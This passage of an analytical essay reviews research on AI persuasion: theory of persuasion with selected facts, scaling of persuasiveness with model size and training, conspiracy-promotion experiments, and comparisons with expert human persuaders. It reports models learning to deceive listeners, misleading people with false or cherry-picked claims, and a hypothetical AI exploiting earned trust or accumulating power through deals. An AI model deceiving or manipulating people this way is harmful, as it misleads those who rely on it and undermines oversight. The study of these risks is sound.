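Now suppose the listener remembers that the persuader picked the facts. Perhaps there are 100 relevant facts, and about 60 would support the claim if it were true and about 50 if it were false. Either way, the persuader could almost certainly find 37 supporting facts, so hearing them is hardly any evidence and the listener should stay at about 10 percent. The same 37 true statements justify near certainty or almost no change, depending on how the speaker gathered them. Checking each statement for accuracy wouldn't reveal how they were chosen.

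Real listeners seem to fall somewhere in between. In experiments with people, persuasive effects have risen roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. If the effect is proportional to that logarithm, going from 12 claims to 37 makes it about 45 percent larger, while the naive listener's shift more than doubles, from 40 points to 89. Another gain of the same size would take about 114 claims in total. People may be discounting the claims because the speaker selected them, they may be getting tired, or the later claims may be weaker or repeat earlier ones. A logarithm has no upper limit, so this pattern doesn't establish a ceiling, but it does mean that each additional claim adds less than the one before.

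True facts can also mislead through the connections people draw between them. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, showed 14 language models truthful social media posts, selected and arranged to suggest rumours that no single post established. Twelve of the models accepted the rumours more than 65 percent of the time. In one case, posts reported that a police officer was at the scene when the Charlie Hebdo attack began, and later that he had died. A model concluded that he was the first victim. Acceptance stayed above 50 percent even when five copies of a model decided by majority vote, so adding reasoners does not protect against a mistake they all make. People may be harder or easier to fool this way than models are.

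Some persuaders offer no evidence at all. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) adds to the theory by including framing, which it defines as messages that shift a listener's belief in a way that may not follow Bayes's rule. *Memory Manipulation* (2026) models a politician who must either present evidence or tell a story that makes voters recall some memories more than others. Voters in this model still infer something from the lack of evidence, so even a good story may make the politician somewhat less credible.

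### Language models as persuaders and listeners

Several teams have had language models play versions of the prosecutor's game. Li and colleagues had models play both sides. The persuaders learned roughly the mixture that the theory predicts, reporting good news honestly and sometimes passing off bad news as good. When the listener could remember earlier rounds, persuaders began fairly honestly, deceived more when deception worked, and then settled at a fairly low rate of deception after too much of it made listeners stop cooperating.

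In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had models argue for claims taken from human debates and measured how far a listener model moved on a 7-point scale. The best persuader, DeepSeek-R1, moved the main listener 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 points over three rounds. It moved another listener 1.48 points with a single message, more than six times as far as the main listener. Cheng and You also trained a small model by rewarding it for successful persuasion, which increased the shift it produced over three rounds from 0.21 to 0.38 points. The trained model also did better against listeners it hadn't trained with.

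These listeners can't have been ideal Bayesians with accurate expectations, because the beliefs of such a Bayesian wouldn't drift in a direction that an observer could predict. The same applies to people. If researchers randomly choose which side an AI argues for, and people tend to move towards that side, those people must be either failing to allow for selection or underestimating how good the arguments will be. The p/t bound therefore applies to ideal reasoners, and real people can exceed it.

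Cheng and colleagues found a more direct violation of Bayes's rule. They asked models to judge cases using evidence from historical trials at London's Old Bailey, and varied only the order of the evidence. The order affected the verdicts, which it wouldn't if the models followed the rule. Persuaders trained against a mixture of rational and biased listeners also changed beliefs 2.5 to 12 percent more than those trained only against Bayesian listeners, so persuaders gain something by learning people's biases.

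*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o3 with human persuaders. Each persuader tried to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing facts selectively. In some games the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in others it had to ask. The target was either a person or a simple program that chose rationally and took every disclosure at face value.

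| Target | Persuader | Success when the target's mind was hidden | Success when it was visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Rational program | Humans | 29% | 22% |
| People given values to act on | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People given values to act on | Humans | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own values | Humans | 37% | 54% |

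The 94 percent comes from only 18 games, and with human targets o3's lead was statistically clear only when the target's mind was visible. Still, o3 was poor at asking the program the right questions and much better at persuading people, who often volunteer what they want. Moore and colleagues also calculated what the rational program would have chosen after reading the same conversations. In the hidden games with assigned values, o3 persuaded people 51 percent of the time but would have persuaded the program only 2 percent of the time. A persuader can evidently succeed with people without the careful planning the theory requires.

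### Are people gullible?

People don't calculate likelihood ratios, but they may have rougher defences that do a similar job. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that humans are much harder to fool than we tend to think. He reasons that if listening had usually harmed our ancestors, they would have stopped listening, and speaking would have been pointless. He therefore thinks we evolved "epistemic vigilance", a set of habits for filtering what we hear. We compare it with what we already believe, assess the arguments, and consider whether the speaker is competent and has a reason to mislead us.

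Mercier also expects these defences to fail by making people too stubborn. Tired or pressured people fall back on their existing views instead of accepting whatever they hear. During the Korean War, Chinese captors tried to indoctrinate thousands of American prisoners, but fewer than two dozen refused to go home. He argues that propaganda works mainly on people who already lean its way, and that many popular falsehoods have few consequences for those who believe them. When a rumour spread that a Washington pizzeria was holding abused children, one believer arrived with a gun, but others only left one-star reviews. This fits the stakes formula well, since the threshold for repeating a rumour is far lower than the threshold for acting on it.

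The evolutionary argument concerns only averages. Listening can be worthwhile overall even if a few people lose their savings to fraud. The argument also concerns human speakers, and vigilance relies on cues that machines may lack or fake. A detailed, fluent answer used to be a reasonable sign that the speaker had studied the subject, but a chatbot can produce one about anything. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models agreed with messages that included explicit calculations. The models agreed 80 percent of the time when the calculations were correct and 56 percent when they were incorrect, so they were checking to some extent. But they also agreed 75 percent of the time when the calculations had no bearing on the decision. In a small evaluation with 25 AI researchers, some said the calculations lent the message authority even when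 they hadn't fully checked them.

Listeners in the study by He and colleagues became more cautious when mistakes led to larger losses. When the researchers tripled the loss from wrongly saying yes, the success rate of messages with calculations fell from 96 to 31 percent. But the success rate of messages that made the same case in everyday language fell only from 58 to 50 percent, so everyday language may weaken this caution.

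I find Mercier most convincing about strangers who ask for something that would burden the listener and obviously benefit themselves. His case is weaker for an adviser who has been right many times and is now giving advice the listener can't check. Vigilant people should trust such an adviser, so a patient manipulator would want to earn that trust.

### Deals that benefit both sides

An AI might be able to persuade people without overcoming their vigilance. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to persuade people to do something is to show them that it is in their interest, which is easiest when it really is. A superhuman AI could be very good at finding actions that benefit both the listener and itself. Binder concludes that honest persuasion sets a lower bound on how persuasive AI could be, and that this bound is probably well above human level for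 a sufficiently intelligent system.

Binder's main example is Lyndon Johnson, who became the Democratic leader in the US Senate when the post had almost no formal power. Johnson learned what each senator wanted and treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades. By persuading senators to swap, he could give them seats they valued more, so they had reason to keep him happy even though many of them disliked and distrusted him. Binder imagines an AI doing the same for far more people, with each successful deal bringing it more information and more customers.

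This is a good argument that Bayesian listeners can be persuaded of a lot, since there is no bound on convincing them of something true. But it applies only to a persuader who can choose what to ask for, so it is no reason to expect large effects when a researcher tells an AI to argue for a particular tax policy. Some of Johnson's influence also wasn't strictly persuasion, because arranging a swap gives a senator a new option. An AI that could only point out existing opportunities would have a lower ceiling, though perhaps still a superhuman one.

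The argument gives no lower bound on how far a listener can be moved to act against their own interest. The persuader can't truthfully argue that such an act is good for the listener, so with a rational listener the tighter limit on false claims applies. Binder describes one way around this, in which each deal may benefit the person who accepts it while adding a little to the AI's power, which everyone would prefer to limit. Anyone who refuses loses the whole benefit and barely slows the AI, so everyone accepts, and nobody has made a mistake. Competing AIs might offer better terms, but Binder worries that small advantages could compound until one of them dominates.

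The other way is to exploit trust the persuader has already earned. Suppose that after a hundred good recommendations, a listener gives the next one a 95 percent chance of being good and needs only 90 percent to act. They will follow it without further evidence, even if it turns out to be ruinous. In Li and colleagues' experiments, listeners with memory limited deception by punishing it, but this works only if they notice the deception and the persuader still needs them afterwards.

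In Moore and colleagues' games, persuasion could also leave people better off than they started but worse off than if they had known all the facts. Some games contained an option that was better for both sides than the target's initial choice, and human targets often found it. In 19 percent of games, they chose something better for themselves than the rational program would have chosen from the same conversation, and they never chose anything worse. But the researchers had built the games so that two facts would lead a rational target to the persuader's favourite proposal, while all the facts would lead to a different one.

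## How persuasion grows with model size, training and information

Larger language models generally know more and reason better than smaller ones, so they should also be more persuasive if extra ability still helps. In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested this with static messages and concluded that a ceiling was "imminent". About a year later, some of the same researchers exceeded the ceiling they had predicted, mostly by changing the conditions.

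### The ceiling of 2024

The 2024 experiment covered 24 models. The smallest had 70 million parameters. The largest were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose developers keep their sizes secret, so the researchers assumed 300 billion for each. Every model wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of ten positions on American policy, such as abolishing the electoral college. The 25,982 participants each read one message, by a model or a person, or none at all, and then gave their opinion. A model with N billion parameters shifted attitudes by roughly

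5.77 + 1.26 × ln(N/37.9)

percentage points. The average effect was therefore 5.77 pp, and each tenfold increase in size added 1.26 × ln 10, or 2.9 pp. Going from 1 to 10 billion parameters bought as much persuasion as going from 100 billion to a trillion, although the second step takes a hundred times as many extra parameters. Neither GPT-4 Turbo nor Claude 3 Opus did significantly better than a model with 7 billion parameters, and no model significantly beat the messages written by people.

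This formula has no ceiling. Its prediction passes 12 pp, the approximate ceiling that Hackenburg and colleagues named, at about 5 trillion parameters and keeps rising. Their case for a ceiling rested more on why larger models did better. They gave each message one point for being legible, one for being on topic and one for arguing for the right side. Models that averaged 2 points or less had no estimated effect on readers, and persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. After the researchers adjusted for this score, a model's size no longer clearly predicted its effect. The leading models already scored 3 out of 3. If larger models were more persuasive only because they completed the task more reliably, making them larger still would not increase their effect.

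But three yes-or-no questions can't distinguish an adequate message from a brilliant one, so a model can score 3 and still have room to become more persuasive. Small models also differ from large ones in many ways besides staying on topic, and the experiment could not separate the effects of these differences.

The journal version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), treats the ceiling as a possibility and compares five curves. The best-fitting curve levels off and predicts that a model with 30 trillion parameters would beat one with 300 billion by only 1.25 percentage points. Under a power law, which never levels off, the gain could be as much as 5 points. When the researchers left out each model in turn and predicted its result from the others, the average errors were 1.40 for the first curve and 1.51 for the second, so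 the data hardly distinguished a curve with a ceiling from one without. The researchers limited their conclusion to single messages from models not trained to persuade.

### Conversation and computing power

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) removed both restrictions. In three experiments with 76,977 British participants, 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement before and after a conversation of two to ten turns with a model. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

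Conversation was about 50% more persuasive than static text. A static message from GPT-4o shifted people's views by 6.1 pp, and a conversation with it shifted them by 2.9 pp more. For GPT-4.5, the static effect was 6.9 pp and conversation added 3.6 pp. An earlier, smaller study, Argyle, Busby and colleagues' *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. Static messages in the *Science* experiments still had effects far below 12 pp, so these results don't refute the 2024 claim about static text, but they show why a ceiling measured in one medium shouldn't be applied to another.

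Larger models were also more persuasive in conversation. The researchers measured scale by compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Each tenfold increase in compute added 1.59 pp (95 percent interval 1.07 to 2.13). A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the training text uses a hundred times the compute, so it would gain about 3.2 pp, close to the 2.9 pp per tenfold increase in parameters found in 2024. Despite these similar results, the 2024 study led to talk of an imminent ceiling, while the later one led to a warning that AI would probably become more persuasive.

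The relationship was much less certain among models that companies had trained for commercial use. Their estimated gain in persuasion was 0.32 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Greater size might therefore no longer make these models more persuasive, or it might help them as much as it helps the rest.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven commercial models in two experiments with 19,145 people. They measured the share of people who supported a policy after the conversation, so their figures aren't comparable with average shifts on a 0 to 100 scale. In August 2025, conversations with AI raised support for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video of up to a minute. The conversations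 took much more of people's time than the video did, and the video represents ordinary campaigning, not the best human persuaders.

Chen and colleagues included xAI's Grok 4 in both experiments, so it is a rough baseline for the newer models they added in November. The table shows how much further than Grok 4 each of the other models moved opinion on a $15 minimum wage, in percentage points of the sample.

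| Developer | Lead over Grok 4, August 2025 | Lead over Grok 4, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: 3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 6.0 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 1.4 | Gemini 3: 2.9 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: −1.0 | GPT-5: 3.8 |

All three developers' newer models improved relative to Grok. But each lead has a standard error of up to about 2 points, and the task changed from always arguing against the higher wage in August to arguing against whatever the participant believed in November. The results are weak evidence of progress and show no sign of a plateau.

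### What training for persuasion adds

Size mattered less than some forms of post-training. OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved people by 8.6 pp, and its March 2025 version, which probably used about the same compute, moved them by 11.8 pp. In a direct comparison, the gap was 3.5 pp. At 1.59 pp per tenfold increase in compute, a developer would need about 160 times the compute to gain 3.5 pp from scale alone. OpenAI doesn't publish its methods in enough detail for outsiders to know what caused the difference.

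Hackenburg and colleagues also used two methods to train models to persuade. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, here about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added only 0.26 pp, which could easily be chance. The second method used a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the persuader drafted 12 or 20 replies, and the person saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the average effect of two of Meta's Llama models by 2.32 pp, from a baseline of 7.3 pp. According to the July 2025 preprint, the smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 to 9 pp, matching the August version of GPT-4o.

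Imitation may have done badly because some listeners are easy to persuade, whatever the persuader writes. A model trained to copy successful conversations therefore copies some replies that succeeded by luck. A reward model that sees the conversation so far can partly account for how persuadable the listener is, and so better judge the reply itself.

An experiment with 835 people gave the opposite ranking. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) first trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on conspiracy websites, mainly to stop it from refusing requests. Further supervised training on persuasive arguments then increased its persuasive effect by 73 percent. A final stage, which taught the model to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments, added almost nothing. But with about 175 people in each group, the 95 percent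 interval for that last gain extends to about three-quarters of the gain from supervised training. The final stage also reused data from the previous stage, so the model had little new to learn. In the same experiment, GPT-4 persuaded people no better than a neutral text. That result is hard to reconcile with the much larger studies, and I would put more weight on those.

Using the reward model to choose among replies increased commercial models' persuasive effect by only 0.63 percentage points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies are more consistent, so choosing among them makes less difference.

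The best-of-n formula helps to show how much may depend on predicting people's reactions. The following sum is an illustration, because it treats each conversation as one choice among 12 candidates and borrows a figure from another experiment. If the candidates' true effects have a standard deviation of σ, and the reward model's predictions have a correlation of r with those effects, the expected gain is

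r × σ × m(12), with m(12) ≈ 1.63.

A gain of 2.32 pp implies that r × σ is about 1.42 pp. In the 2024 experiment, the effects of static messages had a standard deviation of 3.42 pp after the researchers adjusted for differences between models and issues. If candidate conversations vary as much, r is about 0.42, and a perfect predictor (r = 1) would have gained 5.6 pp from the same 12 candidates. The additional 3.3 pp is about the gain predicted by the fitted line for a hundredfold increase in compute.

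If σ is only 2 pp, however, r must already be about 0.71, and a perfect predictor would add less than 1 pp. We could therefore learn a lot about how much better selection could add by measuring how much a model's replies really differ in persuasiveness. Drafting more replies is less promising, because the returns to extra candidates shrink quickly. The selector in these experiments also chose only among replies to the same prompt, so one that could switch between styles of argument would have had more variety to choose from.

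### How much comes from facts

The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight prompts. The basic prompt was an instruction to be as persuasive as possible, and the others suggested a method, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views, did worse than the basic prompt. Both have worked well for human canvassers, so the models may have used them badly.

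Prompts that produced more checkable claims also tended to be more persuasive, by about 0.30 percentage points per additional claim. The March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when the prompt asked for information and fewer than 10 otherwise. Information density explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect between experimental conditions, and 75 percent among commercial models. However, the experiments did not randomize the number of claims separately, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also change the tone, structure or length of a model's replies.

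To estimate what the best combination of model, prompt and training could do, Hackenburg and colleagues predicted which conditions would be most persuasive, then measured the actual effect of the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. These moved people 15.9 pp on average, compared with 9.4 pp across all conditions. Among people who initially disagreed, the effect was about 26 pp (26.1 in the accepted manuscript and 26.5 in the preprint, though the manuscript's percentage increase still matches the preprint figure). The top conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, 16.9 more than usual. At 0.30 pp each, the extra claims would account for about 5 pp of the 6.5 pp difference from the average.

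Chen and colleagues used the same information prompt and found no overall benefit. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points of the sample but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. They also had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten kinds of tactic. Citing named sources and numbers had no detectable association with attitude change. Suggesting an action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest association, which may be because chatbots suggest petitions after the person has already changed their mind.

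The difference in issues may explain part of the conflict. Participants had probably rarely thought about many of the 707 British issues, so almost any relevant fact would have been new to them. Most Americans have heard the main arguments about immigration and the minimum wage. Newer models may also supply enough evidence without a special prompt. If either explanation is right, facts persuade until the listener has heard the important ones, and how much another twenty claims would add depends heavily on the subject.

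### Does truth set a limit?

In the *Science* experiments, changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. When the March version of GPT-4o received the information prompt, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. In the 500 most promising conversations, 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. This could mean that models persuade by lying, in which case an honest model would have a lower ceiling.

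Hackenburg and colleagues found little support for that explanation. When they told one large Llama model to make up facts, it did not become more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Conditions with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Errors may well be a side effect of making many claims. If so, a better-informed model could make just as many claims accurately.

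Most political positions have plenty of true facts in their favour. Sticking to the truth should limit a model more when it argues for something false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it. By the researchers' check, 91 percent of the theories were false. The table gives the average change in belief on a 0 to 100 scale.

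| Model | When arguing for the theory | When arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

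Without the truthfulness instruction, GPT-4o was on average no less persuasive when arguing for false claims than for true ones. An ideal Bayesian would be harder to convince of a false claim than of a true one, but these participants couldn't check the evidence during the conversation. They rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them. Making more false claims didn't clearly make models more persuasive. Of the three newer models in the table, Claude made the fewest false claims and produced the largest increase in belief, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

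The instruction to be truthful cut the increase by almost two-thirds, partly because in some conversations GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it. When it did try to argue for the theory, it kept 64 percent of the standard version's effect, or roughly 7 to 8 points. It did this mostly with true statements, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. The instruction therefore made GPT-4o less persuasive when it argued for a falsehood, but left it quite a lot of room to mislead. The instruction made no detectable difference to arguments against the theories.

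The table omits OpenAI's GPT-5.2 because it mostly didn't follow the prompt to promote the theories. It argued against them in 62.5 percent of conversations and refused in another 15.6 percent, and average belief fell by 14 points. That result reflects how OpenAI trained the model, so we can't use it to estimate how much the model could have raised belief if it had complied.

In the first experiment, 16 percent of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against a theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued in favour. The averages don't show this difference, which may come partly from the scale, since participants started at about 55 on average and had more room to fall than to rise. The researchers then told the people who had heard the case for a theory that the model had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its claims. Their belief fell to about 6 points below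 where it had started.

Arguments for and against a conspiracy theory differed more in their effect on what people said they would share publicly than on what they believed. In the last experiment, participants wrote a social media post before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory reduced the proportion who said they would share a post supporting it by 24 percentage points. Arguments in favour increased that proportion by at most 9 points, and even the largest increases could have been chance. Sharing a conspiracy theory can damage someone's reputation, so it should take more confidence than reporting belief in it on a survey slider.

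### Reading a logarithmic curve

Returns that diminish need not stop. With the *Science* study's figures, a model trained with k times the compute of the leading models of early 2025 would have an effect of about

10.6 + 1.59 × log₁₀ k.

This gives 12.2 pp for ten times the compute and 13.8 pp for a hundred times. Reaching 15.9 pp through scale alone would take more than 2,000 times the compute, although Hackenburg and colleagues had already reached that level by combining a good model with a good prompt and extra training. This growth must stop at the top of the rating scale, but an audience that starts at 50 would get there only with about 10²⁵ times the compute, and cost would stop developers long before then.

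The pace of progress also depends on how fast compute grows. If developers quadrupled compute every year, the same logarithmic curve would imply a gain of just under 1 pp every year. Persuasion could therefore keep improving for a long time despite diminishing returns to each extra unit of compute.

A logarithmic fit also cannot rule out a ceiling just beyond the data. A curve that is about to flatten can look almost identical to one that keeps rising, as the 2024 data showed. In the *Science* study, a flexible curve predicted the results no better than a straight line on the logarithmic scale. That is evidence against a strong bend within the tested range, which ended with models from early 2025, but it provides little evidence about models far above that range.

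Persuasion could keep rising even if making models bigger, with nothing else changed, stopped helping. Post-training and prompting increased persuasion at a fixed model size, and a better predictor of people's reactions might increase it further. A flat curve for size therefore wouldn't establish a ceiling. Allowing for sampling error, the ceiling for a short political conversation with paid participants must be at least about 15.9 percentage points, but how much higher it is can't be determined from any of the fitted curves.

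## AI against expert human persuaders

The experiments on size and training mostly compared AI with a control group or with other AI, so they don't show whether a skilled person would have done as well in the same chat window. Early comparisons with people gave mixed results. A 2025 meta-analysis that Tadepalli describes pooled seven of them and found AI about as persuasive as humans on average. But in many such studies, the human persuaders earned little or nothing for succeeding, so they may not have tried very hard.

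### Amateurs with a bonus

For *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) split 1,242 Americans into quiz takers and persuaders. Each quiz had ten questions with two possible answers. The persuader was either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had secret instructions to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful persuaders earned £10 on top of a £5 fee.

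Quiz takers chose the answer Claude was arguing for 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 59.9 percent for human persuaders. The gap was small when the persuader argued for the right answer (88.6 against 85.1 percent), partly because scores that high leave little room for improvement. It was larger for wrong answers (45.7 against 35.4 percent). Those last two figures overstate the effect of misleading arguments, because people who took the quiz alone got about 30 percent of the answers wrong. Compared with the solo quiz, Claude's misleading arguments lowered accuracy by 15.1 percentage points and human persuaders' lowered it by 7.8.

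About 91 percent of Claude's partners realised they were talking to an AI, so its success didn't depend on passing as human. Its lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly a point with each later question, for reasons the experiment didn't establish. Claude's messages averaged 29 words and the humans' averaged 13, and length mattered a great deal in the later comparison with experts.

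### Debating champions and professional canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a much harder test of AI persuasion. Clark quoted this June 2026 study in *Import AI*, and the figures here come from its November revision. In four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with an AI or a human stranger, without being told which. In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on British policy, typically for about 14 minutes. Participants answered three questions about the policy on a 0 to 100 scale before and after the conversation, and a control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

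The human persuaders ranged from ordinary people to professionals:

| Persuaders | Number | Selection and preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | Recruits from an online research panel |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament |
| Elite debaters | 56 | World championship debaters, with about five practice conversations each |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | Debaters who also trained with a coaching tool |
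| Professional canvassers | 19 | Fundraisers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations, who saw the issues a week ahead |

The experts had good reason to prepare, with bonuses of up to £1,000 and pay of £140 an hour for the canvassers. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and used the information prompt that had worked best in the *Science* experiments.

In the first two experiments, AI moved people 13.9 percentage points (pp) on average. Elite debaters moved them 6.0 pp less, or about 8 pp. Canvassers moved people 6.9 pp, which was 5.9 pp less than the AI in their own experiment. Laypeople were also less persuasive than AI, but expertise doesn't seem to have helped much. Among conversations with people who later returned for a follow-up survey, the immediate effect of all human persuaders combined was 7.3 pp, so laypeople were probably not far behind the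 elite debaters. AI's lead held in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, so it didn't depend on a few receptive kinds of listener.

In the second experiment, debaters could use a tool to practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results, and see what the AI would have said at key moments. Coached debaters still fell 4.1 percentage points short of the AI. They did about 2 points better than uncoached debaters, but this difference was not statistically significant and, even if real, closed only a third of the gap.

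None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders exceeded AI's average. (Some people account for two estimates because debaters could take part before and after coaching.) After adjusting for chance differences in whom each persuader talked to, the statistical model estimated that persuaders' true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points within a class. If that is right, a debater would have to be more than eight standard deviations above average to match AI.

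That estimate is less certain than it looks. The elite debaters held about 18 conversations each. If individual reactions have a standard deviation of 20 points, chance alone would give the debaters' averages a standard deviation of 20/√18, or 4.7 pp. If the debaters' true persuasiveness also had a standard deviation of 5 pp, the total would rise to 6.9 pp, which should be noticeable among 56 people. With a true standard deviation of 2 pp, the total would be only 5.1 pp, which is hard to tell from chance, yet about one debater in 740 would be as persuasive as AI. So it's unlikely that many debaters are exceptionally good at this task, but the data can't exclude one extraordinary person.

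People with such different training may have gotten similar results because skill matters little in a short chat about policy with a stranger. Another possible explanation is that typing speed limited everyone equally in the chat window.

### Slowing the AI down

To test the effect of speed and length, the second experiment included an AI that had to write at the debaters' pace. Each reply appeared after a random delay averaging 92 seconds. The target for length was 51 words per message, the debaters' average in the first experiment. Models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers changed the length they asked for each day, according to

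ℓ = (E − pM) / (1 − p).

E is the debaters' average length, M is the AI's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations completed. For example, if the AI had averaged 60 words after 40 percent of its conversations, the next day's instruction would set a target of (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6 = 45 words, to bring the AI's final average down to the debaters' 51.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Shortfall against unrestricted AI |
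|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 pp |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 pp |
| Slowed-down AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 pp |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | None |

The restrictions made the AI 4.2 pp less persuasive, leaving it level with the coached debaters. The number of fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. The uncoached debaters did slightly worse than the slowed-down AI, but that comparison is rough because they took part in a different experiment.

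Trained humans and a language model got about the same result when they wrote the same amount at the same speed. A ceiling of roughly 10 pp for conversations at that pace would produce this pattern, but the match could also be a coincidence. Repeating the slow condition with each new generation of models would help to tell which. If better models still score about 10 pp at 55 words a message, the limit probably comes from the conversation format rather than the persuader. If they score higher, the tie only reflected how persuasive the earlier model was.

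The conditions also put the humans at some disadvantage. To keep out AI-generated text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. A real campaign worker could paste in prepared paragraphs. Nobody has yet tested how much good prepared answers would narrow the gap.

### Better arguments or more of them

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the logarithm of the number of claims per conversation accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. Once they adjusted for the number of claims, they found no clear difference between AI and humans. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, so length alone is unlikely to explain the effect.

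People's ratings of their partners are consistent with this. When the AI had to slow down, ratings of its arguments and of how much people had learned fell by about 12 points, while ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7. The human persuaders reported relying mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening in 71 percent of their conversations, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the ones built on facts.

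Even so, slowing the AI changed the length of its messages and the wait between them as well as the number of claims, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the number of claims. The information prompt's mixed results in Chen and colleagues' experiments are also hard to explain if claims work the same way whatever else a model is doing.

It is also unclear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little. Alternatively, listeners may respond mainly to the one argument that suits them, which a longer list is more likely to contain. Under the best-of-n formula, if the strength of claims is normally distributed around zero, the best of 37 is about 31 percent stronger than the best of 12. The AI's actual effect was about 43 percent larger without the restrictions. A third possibility is that people treat the number of claims itself as a sign that the case is strong.

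These explanations imply different ceilings. If listeners need only the right argument, an AI that knew them well could achieve with three claims what now takes 37. If the number of claims sways them, the effect might fade as people learn that a machine can produce 37 claims for any position. Participants weren't good at judging the claims themselves. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

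### Reading speed as the next limit

The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, including the time they spent thinking. AI isn't held back by writing speed, so the limit becomes how fast the other person can read. In a typical conversation, the AI sent about 1,760 words over six turns, an average of 294 words per turn. At a common reading speed of 240 words a minute, reading them takes a little over seven minutes, half the length of the conversation.

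A rough calculation shows how much further this approach could go. Suppose people did nothing but read for 14 minutes, which comes to about 3,360 words. With the unrestricted AI's density of about 2.1 claims per 100 words, they would meet about 70 claims. The slowed-down AI was more concise, with about 3.6 claims per 100 words, and at that density they would meet about 120. The fall from 37 claims to 12 cost 4.2 pp, which on a logarithmic curve means 3.7 pp for each unit of the natural logarithm. The predicted effect of n claims is then

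13.9 + 3.7 × ln(n/37),

or about 16 pp for 70 claims and 18 pp for 120.

So even if readers never paused to think or answer, AI could gain only 2 to 4 pp over its current level. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because people who read 120 claims in a row won't take them all in. This limit applies to adding more claims of the present quality in the same time, and the formula doesn't rule out exceeding it with better-chosen claims. In the *Science* experiments, the most promising conversations averaged 15.9 pp with only 22.5 claims, although they covered a different and much larger set of issues.

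### Persuasion by voice

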